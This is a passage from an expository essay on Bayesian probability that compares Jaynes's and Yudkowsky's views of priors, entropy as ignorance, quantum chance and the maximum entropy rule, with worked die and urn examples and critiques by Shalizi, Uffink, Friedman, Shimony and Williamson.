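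Yudkowsky endorses the habit in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (July 2008), but he draws a conclusion that he never saw Jaynes spell out. He concludes that there are no probabilities outside a mind, and that every mind that learns from evidence has some prior. Suppose a lottery sells 100 million tickets, and you give yours a one in 100 million chance of winning. Another mind, born with a prior of 0.9 that your ticket will win, has seen the same evidence and reasons just as consistently. Each of you thinks the other is badly wrong. The draw won't prove which probability was correct, because it will only show whether the ticket wins.

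Yudkowsky still says that the probability of winning the lottery really is one in 100 million. You work out the odds by thinking about lottery balls, not brains, so it doesn't matter that another brain would compute something else, just as a faulty calculator that shows 2 + 3 = 6 doesn't change the sum. You can only judge other priors by your own, and by your own prior the other mind is wrong. Yudkowsky calls probability "subjectively objective" because it exists in your mind, but you can't change it by wishing.

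Jaynes and Yudkowsky differ over what comes after the bar in P(A | I). Jaynes puts information there, which two people can share, while Yudkowsky includes a mind's whole way of learning, which they may not share. So Jaynes can accuse the hopeful ticket holder of faulty reasoning, while Yudkowsky can only call him wrong. Jaynes has the better case in the lottery example, because nothing in the information distinguishes this ticket from the others, and nobody can consistently give each of the 100 million tickets a 90% chance of being the only winner. A mind that expects complicated explanations to be truer than simple ones is harder to refute, because the explanations aren't interchangeable the way the tickets are. Jaynes needed a general rule for choosing priors in such cases, and his main candidate was maximum entropy.

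Yudkowsky's other example is the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, which nobody knew in 2008, though computers have since calculated past it. Until then it was reasonable to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10, even though the answer was fixed. The example supports Jaynes's view that probability describes ignorance, but it doesn't fit his robot, which would have to be certain of the digit because the digit follows logically from the definition of pi.

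### Entropy as ignorance

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, which is why heat flows from hot things to cold ones and no machine can turn warm water into ice cubes and electricity. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this law "essentially Bayesian". He starts from Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics. Each possible arrangement of a system's particles, with their positions and momenta, can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. If you know only that the system is in a certain region of this space, that region will move and change shape over time but keep the same volume. The logarithm of the volume is the entropy, which measures how much you don't know about the system.

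His example has two parts, X with eight states and Y with four. You know that X is in state 1 but know nothing about Y, which leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits of entropy. The laws of physics then turn these into four new possibilities, in which Y is always in state 1 and X is in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. Y has lost 2 bits and X has gained 2, much as a refrigerator cools its contents by heating the kitchen. If keeping track of X's four possible states is too much trouble and you remember only that X is somewhere from 2 to 8, its entropy is log₂ 7. The total has then risen from 2 bits to about 2.8 because you discarded information.

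Yudkowsky concludes that if you knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of hot water, the water would be cold in a real thermodynamic sense. You could extract electricity and leave ice behind by opening a tiny gate for fast molecules and closing it to slow ones. An ordinary thermometer would still read hot, so the claim is about how much work you could get out of the water. Many readers didn't believe it, and a later LessWrong post, *Entropy and Temperature*, attributes their doubts to a common misunderstanding of temperature. The general idea has support among physicists, who now tend to see entropy as relative to an observer, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024).

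### Shalizi's backward arrow

The statistician Cosma Shalizi had already raised a difficulty for this view in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (2004), where he argues that an observer who keeps learning should see entropy fall. The numbers below are only an illustration.

1. An observer measures a system and considers 16 detailed states equally likely. The entropy is 4 bits.
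2. Time passes. The laws of motion are reversible, so 16 possible states lead to 16 possible states, and the entropy is still 4 bits.
3. The observer measures again and updates by Bayes's theorem. Only 8 of the states fit the new reading, so the entropy is 3 bits.
4. The observer repeats this. On average a measurement can't make anyone more uncertain, so on average the entropy never rises.

Reversible laws, Bayesian updating, and the claim that thermodynamic entropy is the observer's uncertainty together imply that ice cubes should form in glasses of water and milk should unstir itself from coffee. To avoid this, Shalizi would give up the claim about entropy, and he notes that one can do so and still treat probabilities as degrees of belief. In a 2004 blog post, *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!*, he jokes, admittedly unfairly, that on the Bayesian view water boils because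 he becomes sufficiently ignorant of its molecules.

Jaynes's own derivation of the second law avoids step 3. After each measurement he starts again with the highest-entropy distribution that fits the current reading. The old distribution, carried forward in time, also fits that reading, so the new distribution's entropy can't be lower. Shalizi replies that this ignores what the observer learned earlier. He adds that Jaynes did use earlier information when he needed it, as in spin-echo experiments, where a pulse brings back a magnetic signal that seemed to have died away.

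Jaynes gives a fuller account of the law in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, and it suggests a better reply. An experimenter controls a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and volume. Let W be the volume of all the detailed states compatible with their values. Then the entropy is

S = k log W

where k is a constant. By Liouville's theorem, no process that works every time can squeeze a large volume of states into a smaller one, just as nobody can pump all the water from a full tank into a smaller tank. Jaynes therefore regards the second law as a limit on what experimenters can do reproducibly.

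On this definition, an observer's memories don't lower the entropy. Suppose gas spreads from the left half of a box to fill it. An observer who remembers where the gas started knows more about its molecules than can be learned from the pressure and volume, but can't use that knowledge to push a piston. In a spin-echo experiment, the experimenter can use the history, so a Jaynesian can count it when calculating the entropy without contradiction. Entropy then depends on which quantities someone chooses to control, and one system can have many entropies, each useful for a different purpose. Jaynes imagines a Mr. B who secretly controls a quantity Mr. A doesn't know about, and who therefore seems to Mr. A to break the second law at will.

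This reply preserves the second law, but entropy can no longer be simply equated with whatever the observer doesn't know. Shalizi's preferred definition, the logarithm of the volume W compatible with the current large-scale state, is essentially Jaynes's formula. They would still disagree about whether W measures ignorance, but that disagreement matters much less.

Yudkowsky is more vulnerable to Shalizi's argument, because in his example a glass of water gets colder as a particular person learns about it. His essay contains two possible answers. One is that observing takes thermodynamic work, so entropy rises somewhere else. Shalizi anticipated this and pointed out that the entropy of the observed system would still fall, whereas the entropy of real coffee rises as the milk mixes in. The other is that real observers can't keep track of ever more convoluted regions of possible states, so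 they lose information. That explains why entropy rises, but it makes entropy depend on the observer's computing power as well as their observations.

In *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics*, Tegmark (2011) accepts that observing a system lowers its entropy, and restates the second law to allow for this. In his version, a system's entropy can fall only if it interacts with the observer and rise only if it interacts with the rest of its environment. A cup of coffee constantly interacts with air and light that nobody is tracking, so its entropy can rise even while someone watches it.

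### Chance in quantum mechanics

An atom of radium-226 has about a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years, and no known fact about the atom allows a better estimate. According to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is nothing more to know. Jaynes considered this the clearest case of mistaking ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. He argued that an experiment can show only that nobody has found a cause for an event, not that no cause exists, and that physicists who are sure there is none will not look for one.

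Jaynes knew that experiments on pairs of particles seemed to count against his view. Two particles with opposite spins fly far apart, and by measuring one you learn at once what result the other would give if measured in the same direction. Jaynes compared this to drawing two balls from an urn that contains one red ball. If you learn that the second ball was red, you know that the first was not, although the second draw can't have affected the first. He concluded that only an inference travels faster than light in the particle experiments.

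The urn explains why the particles always disagree when both experimenters measure in the same direction, but it can't explain all the results when they measure in different directions. Suppose each particle carries a preset answer, up or down, for each of three directions 120 degrees apart, and its partner carries the opposite answers. With three directions and two possible answers, each particle must have the same answer for at least two directions. So if the experimenters choose different directions at random, their results should be opposite at least 1/3 of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts 1/4, and experiments support that prediction. Jaynes suspected that the physicist John Bell, who proved the first result of this kind in 1964, had overlooked hidden causes that change over time. But even if the answers change, the minimum of 1/3 applies at every moment. Jaynes admitted that a major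 mystery remained.

These results allow hidden causes only with other unusual assumptions, usually that some influences travel faster than light, so they don't prove that nature is indeterminate. The many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky favors, needs neither chance nor hidden causes, because every result happens in some branch of the universe. Even under that interpretation, someone who knows everything about the radium atom can't predict whether they will find it decayed, and everyone with that knowledge would give the same probability. A Bayesian can call this probability a physical chance, and agree that anyone who knows it should be 50% confident of a decay, but still deny that the coin under Yudkowsky's hand has a chance of its own.

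## Maximum entropy and the choice of priors

Cox's theorem fixes how Jaynes's robot combines probabilities, but leaves open which ones it starts from. Jaynes's main answer was the rule of maximum entropy, which he introduced in 1957. Among all the distributions that fit what you know, choose the one with the highest entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, entropy measures how many bits of information you expect to gain by seeing the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that is certain to land heads has none. So if you choose a distribution with less entropy than the facts allow, you are in effect claiming knowledge you don't have.

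### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes's standard example is a die whose throws average 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw, knowing only that average. Many distributions have the right average. One gives 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each, but it has an entropy of only 1 bit and rules out the other four faces for no reason.

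To find the highest entropy, add a multiplier for each constraint (α for the probabilities adding up to 1, λ for the average) and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0

The solution is an exponential:

pᵢ = exp(λi) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(λi) over the six faces, and λ takes whatever value gives the right average. For an average of 4.5, λ is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

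| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Without the constraint on the average, λ is zero and every face gets 1/6. If you know the expected values of several quantities, each adds a term to the exponent.

### The same prior for the same information

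Jaynes (1968) argues in *Prior Probabilities* that people should follow the robot's rule of consistency, so anyone with the same information should assign the same prior probabilities. He thought nobody could dispute this when it was stated so plainly. Subjective Bayesians don't insist on it, and he thought their personal probabilities belonged to psychology. Frequentists avoided the problem by refusing to use priors unless they came from frequency data. Maximum entropy seemed to offer a middle way, because the resulting prior describes a state of knowledge but doesn't depend on whose knowledge it is.

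The rule needs what Jaynes calls testable information, meaning that anyone can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "θ is less than 6" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" is not, even if you respect Jones's judgment.

Critics often objected that real dice have no reason to follow such a distribution. Jaynes answered by relating the rule to frequencies. Of all the possible sequences of 1,000 throws that average 4.5, about 95% contain between 327 and 368 sixes, close to the 347 that the rule predicts. If a real die gave very different results, Jaynes would take this, like any wrong prediction, as a sign of some unknown influence. He thought the rule was most useful in those cases.

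### Urns that teach and urns that don't

Counting sequences in this way treats all of them as equally probable beforehand. Yudkowsky strongly objected to starting from such a prior. He adopted much less of maximum entropy than of Jaynes's other ideas, and his clearest discussion of it in the Sequences is a warning.

Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) describes an urn of ten balls, each red or white. You draw three without putting them back, and all are red. The probability that the fourth is red depends on what you knew about how someone filled the urn. The last row of the table adds the case where all 1,024 sequences of ten balls are equally probable.

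| Prior information | Three reds | Four reds | Fourth red, given three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five balls are red and five white | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |
| Each ball was red with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| A monkey threw in balls, each red with probability 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/4 |
| All sequences are equally probable | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

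In the first two cases the probability of red starts at 1/2, but seeing the same three balls lowers it in one case and raises it in the other. In a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky concludes that the prior is really the whole distribution over sequences, not just the 1/2, and that it includes how you will respond to everything you might see.

In the last case you learn nothing, because half of the remaining sequences continue with a red ball. Van Horn's robot learned nothing from nine black ravens for the same reason. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a coin in *Inductive prior*, a page on LessWrong. Someone who starts with this prior and sees thirty heads in a row still gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads. Jaynes's book also describes a "poorly informed robot" with this problem. In the comments on *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky exempts methods that maximize entropy subject to constraints,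 so he was not rejecting Jaynes's rule as a whole.

The warning confused some readers in LessWrong's 2011 rerun of the essay. One objected in the thread that a uniform prior does change with evidence. Another suggested that Yudkowsky meant maximum entropy over the draws, not over the parameters of a model, which resolves the confusion. The prior in the table's second row is uniform over the unknown probability that a ball is red, so its predictions change quickly as balls are drawn, while the prior in the last row is uniform over sequences of draws, so its predictions never change. The advice to "assume as little as possible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the prior should be uniform over.

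Yudkowsky prefers priors that favor simple patterns. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program that lists thirty coin flips needs about 30 bits to store them. If a program that prints heads forever takes 20 bits, it gets about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much weight as the first program, so after thirty heads you would confidently expect another.

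No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could have a basic word for "green until 2030 and blue afterward", which would make that hypothesis about emeralds as short as "green". Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, examines the trouble such alternatives cause for several natural choices of prior. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, reluctantly concludes that rationality permits even uniform priors that prevent people from learning as we think they should. His earlier work had required such priors.

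### The widget factory

A later LessWrong post treats maximum entropy more favorably, using an example adapted from Jaynes's book. The manager of a widget factory has to decide how many widgets to paint red, yellow and green. At first he considers every number of orders from 0 to 99 equally likely for each color. If the sales department tells him that there are at least 40 green orders today, he can use Bayes's theorem to rule out the numbers below 40.

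Suppose he instead finds from past records that daily orders average 25 for red, 50 for yellow and 5 for green, and wants his expectations for today to match. "The expected number of green orders is 5" describes his own distribution, not today's orders, so he can't put it into Bayes's theorem as evidence, but he can use it as a constraint when maximizing entropy. For green, this gives zero orders a probability of about 1/6 and makes each higher number of orders about 5/6 as likely as the number before it.

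The post also shows that maximum entropy can reproduce the Bayesian update. Suppose a quantity equals 1 if there are at least 40 green orders and 0 otherwise, and its expected value must be 1. The distribution with the highest entropy is then uniform over the numbers from 40 up, which is the same distribution that Bayes's theorem gives.

This works because the manager started from a uniform distribution, which isn't always sensible. The post imagines two people who study the same die. One records every face, while the other sorts the throws into "six" and "not six". With no constraints, maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 1/6 for the first person and 1/2 for the second. The remedy is to maximize relative entropy,

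−Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where q is a reference distribution. If the second person sets q to 1/6 for "six" and 5/6 for "not six", the two agree. With q as the prior, relative entropy also reproduces Bayes's theorem when the prior isn't uniform. But q has to come from somewhere, so relative entropy is a way of revising a prior and can't supply the first one.

Jaynes recognized this difficulty for continuous quantities. A participant in the LessWrong thread *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* gives an example from chemistry, where a reaction rate depends on an unknown positive constant A. The equation can equally well use a = log A. A prior that is flat in A is not flat in a, so which should be flat? Jaynes proposed looking for changes to the problem that shouldn't affect the answer. If the choice of units tells you nothing about A, then multiplying A by any constant c should leave the prior f unchanged:

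f(A) = c × f(cA)

Only a prior proportional to 1/A satisfies this for every c, and that prior is flat in a. The argument is elegant when a problem has such a symmetry, but many problems do not have one.

### Does an observed average fix an expectation?

A commenter on the post about the widget factory asked why the manager should take the average of past orders as the expected value for today, instead of starting with a prior over whole sequences of days and updating it on the average by Bayes's theorem. The two methods would usually give different answers.

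A die with faces 1, 2 and 3 shows how maximum entropy and Bayesian updating can give different probabilities. If a very large number of throws average exactly 2, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3 on the next throw. A Bayesian who starts by considering every possible bias of the die equally likely also considers every combination of face counts equally likely. An average of 2 means that there were as many 1s as 3s. The number of each is equally likely to be anything from zero to half the throws, so on average each makes up a quarter of the throws and 2s make up the other half. The Bayesian therefore gives 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the next throw. Another LessWrong puzzle raises the same problem with a six-sided die and a billion throws.

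A prior that makes all sequences of throws equally probable doesn't justify the rule either. If 1,000 throws of a six-sided die averaged 4.5, the probability that a throw picked at random from those 1,000 was a six is about 0.347, which matches the rule. But under this prior, the probability that the next throw is a six is still 1/6, because past throws carry no information about future ones. Jaynes's counting argument therefore supports the rule for throws inside the sample, but his example is about a throw outside it.

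The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink criticized this step in a 1996 paper. He called the practice of setting expected values equal to observed averages the "constraint rule", and argued that Jaynes had not justified it. Other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on Uffink's work gave a simple example. If 40 of 100 throws of a die are a 1 or a 2, and you use that fact instead of the mean, the rule gives 20% each to 1 and 2 and 15% to each other face. The commenter concluded that the subjectivity had only moved from the choice of prior to the choice of statistic. In thermodynamics, physical theory identifies energy as the quantity to use, but a data set alone does not show which statistic to choose.

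Another participant replied that the mean is a premise, and that the rule gives the right answer if you know the mean. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but in practice people know the average of a sample, not the true mean. Someone who constrains a thousand statistics from a few hundred observations will reproduce the noise in that sample.

### Friedman and Shimony's proof

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that the rule conflicts with probability theory. Friedman restated the argument for the energy states of a physical system in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973), but it applies equally to a die.

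Suppose you will soon learn the die's expected value and then apply the rule. By the law of total probability, your probability now for "3 or 4" must equal the average of the probabilities you might have afterward, weighted by how likely you consider each. With no information, the rule gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3. Afterward, each face will be some factor r times as probable as the one before it, so the three pairs of faces have probabilities in proportion to

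- 3 and 4: r^(1/2) + r^(−1/2)
- 2 and 5: r^(3/2) + r^(−3/2)
- 1 and 6: r^(5/2) + r^(−5/2)

When r is 1, all three sums equal 2. As r moves away from 1, the sums for the outer pairs grow faster than the sum for 3 and 4, so the share of "3 or 4" drops below 1/3. It is 28% if the expected value is 4.5 or 2.5, and 10% if it is 5.5 or 1.5. Numbers that never exceed 1/3 can average 1/3 only if they all equal 1/3, so you have to be certain in advance that the expected value will be 3.5.

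This can cost you money. You would pay 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the die lands on 3 or 4. After learning that the expected value is 4.5, you would sell the ticket back for 28 cents, and you would also lose money if the expected value were 2.5. Someone who knows how you reason can sell you the ticket before either of you knows the expected value and buy it back afterward, with no risk of a loss.

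Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* (1972), saw no inconsistency, because they thought "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" express the same information and so lead to the same distribution. Friedman replied that this assumes the rule is correct, which was the point in dispute. Learning from measurements that a die averages 3.5 is also different from knowing nothing about it. Gage and Hestenes, who also defended the rule, pointed out that ignorance already implies an expected value of 3.5. Friedman agreed, but expecting 3.5 now doesn't guarantee that you will still expect 3.5 after seeing evidence. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) rejected a further defense and extended the criticism.

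Jaynes replied in 1978 that an expected value is a property of a distribution, not an event, so nobody can assign it a probability or condition on it. An observed average is an event, and should be handled with Bayes's theorem. This reply blocks the proof, but it also gives up the most natural use of the rule, which is to take an observed average as the constraint. Jaynes had done this himself in 1968 for an impurity atom in a crystal, where the constraint was the average of a quantity "in many previous instances".

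### A shortcut for large samples

Shalizi, whose argument about the arrow of time also concerned Jaynes's use of entropy, thinks the maximum entropy rule works for a different reason than Jaynes supposed. In his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006, last updated July 2025), he praises the method in equilibrium statistical mechanics but says that as a general prescription for inference it "sucks".

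One of his complaints is that the rule produces only exponential families, distributions with the same general form as the one for Jaynes's die, and many real data don't fit that form. You can get almost any single distribution by choosing a strange enough constraint, but the family it belongs to will generally be wrong. Matching the average can also mislead. Some models of random networks have two likely kinds of outcome, one on each side of the average, and almost never produce an outcome near it.

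Shalizi also thinks the comparison between physics and statistics is poor. A physicist measures a few large-scale quantities and can't see the individual molecules, whereas a statistician usually has every observation. If the statistician constrains the expected frequencies to match all the data, the maximum entropy rule returns the observed frequencies. Keeping only the average means assuming that nothing else in the data matters, which may be a good assumption but isn't logically required.

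Shalizi explains the method's successes with Sanov's theorem, a result in probability. If you draw many very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with a certain average, the frequencies in the samples you keep will almost always be close to the highest-entropy distribution with that average. Jaynes used the same fact to connect his rule with frequencies, but Shalizi takes it to show that the rule is a shortcut for an ordinary probability calculation, valid when the sample is large and the starting distribution is uniform. The example of the three-sided die supports him, because a different starting distribution gave a different answer.

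### Williamson's defense

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a version of the rule that avoids some of these problems. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson 2023), he requires rational beliefs to obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence, and otherwise favor no possibility over another. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and you know that one of them has a probability of 0.1, you should give each of the others 0.3. Unlike Jaynes, Williamson accepts that probabilities exist in the world, and that beliefs should match them where the evidence reveals them. His constraints can therefore come from estimates of these probabilities, so he doesn't need to set an expected value directly from an observed average.

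He justifies the rule by the losses it avoids. Suppose you lose −log₂ p when an outcome to which you gave probability p occurs. With Jaynes's probabilities for the die, your expected loss is 2.33 bits whatever the true chances of the faces, as long as the true average is 4.5. Any other distribution does worse against at least one such die. If you ignored the average and gave every face 1/6, you would always lose 2.58 bits. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grunwald, 2000) also interprets the rule as part of a game, and uses this to distinguish ways of applying it that avoid many cases of the "six or not six" problem. The guarantee is a good reason to be cautious when you trust the constraint and know nothing else, but it doesn't protect you if the true average is not 4.5.

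Williamson is willing to depart from Bayes's theorem when it conflicts with maximum entropy, which puzzled people on LessWrong. A 2011 post, *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism*, discusses an example from his book of the same name. You know that Peterson is Scandinavian, and think he is a Swede with probability 0.2 and a Norwegian with probability 0.8. You also give probability 0.2 to the claim that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, split evenly between the cases where Peterson is a Swede and where he is a Norwegian. When you learn that the claim is true, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 that Peterson is a Swede. Williamson prefers the maximum entropy answer, 0.8.

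The poster thought 0.5 was clearly right. If Peterson were a randomly chosen Scandinavian, the prior should have split the 0.2 into 0.16 and 0.04, and Bayes's theorem would then give 0.8 as well. Commenters added that the even split implied some other information about Peterson that Williamson was ignoring, and that Jaynes had warned against this. They were right if the prior reflected evidence. If it was only a guess, 0.8 is the better answer, but the mistake was then in the prior, not in Bayes's theorem.

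Some object that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Williamson replies that people should use the most basic possibilities their language can express. Languages evolve to describe the world efficiently, so their categories carry some evidence about it. This reply is plausible for a die, because people already have words for the six faces, but it helps less with a new scientific problem, where finding the right categories may be most of the work.
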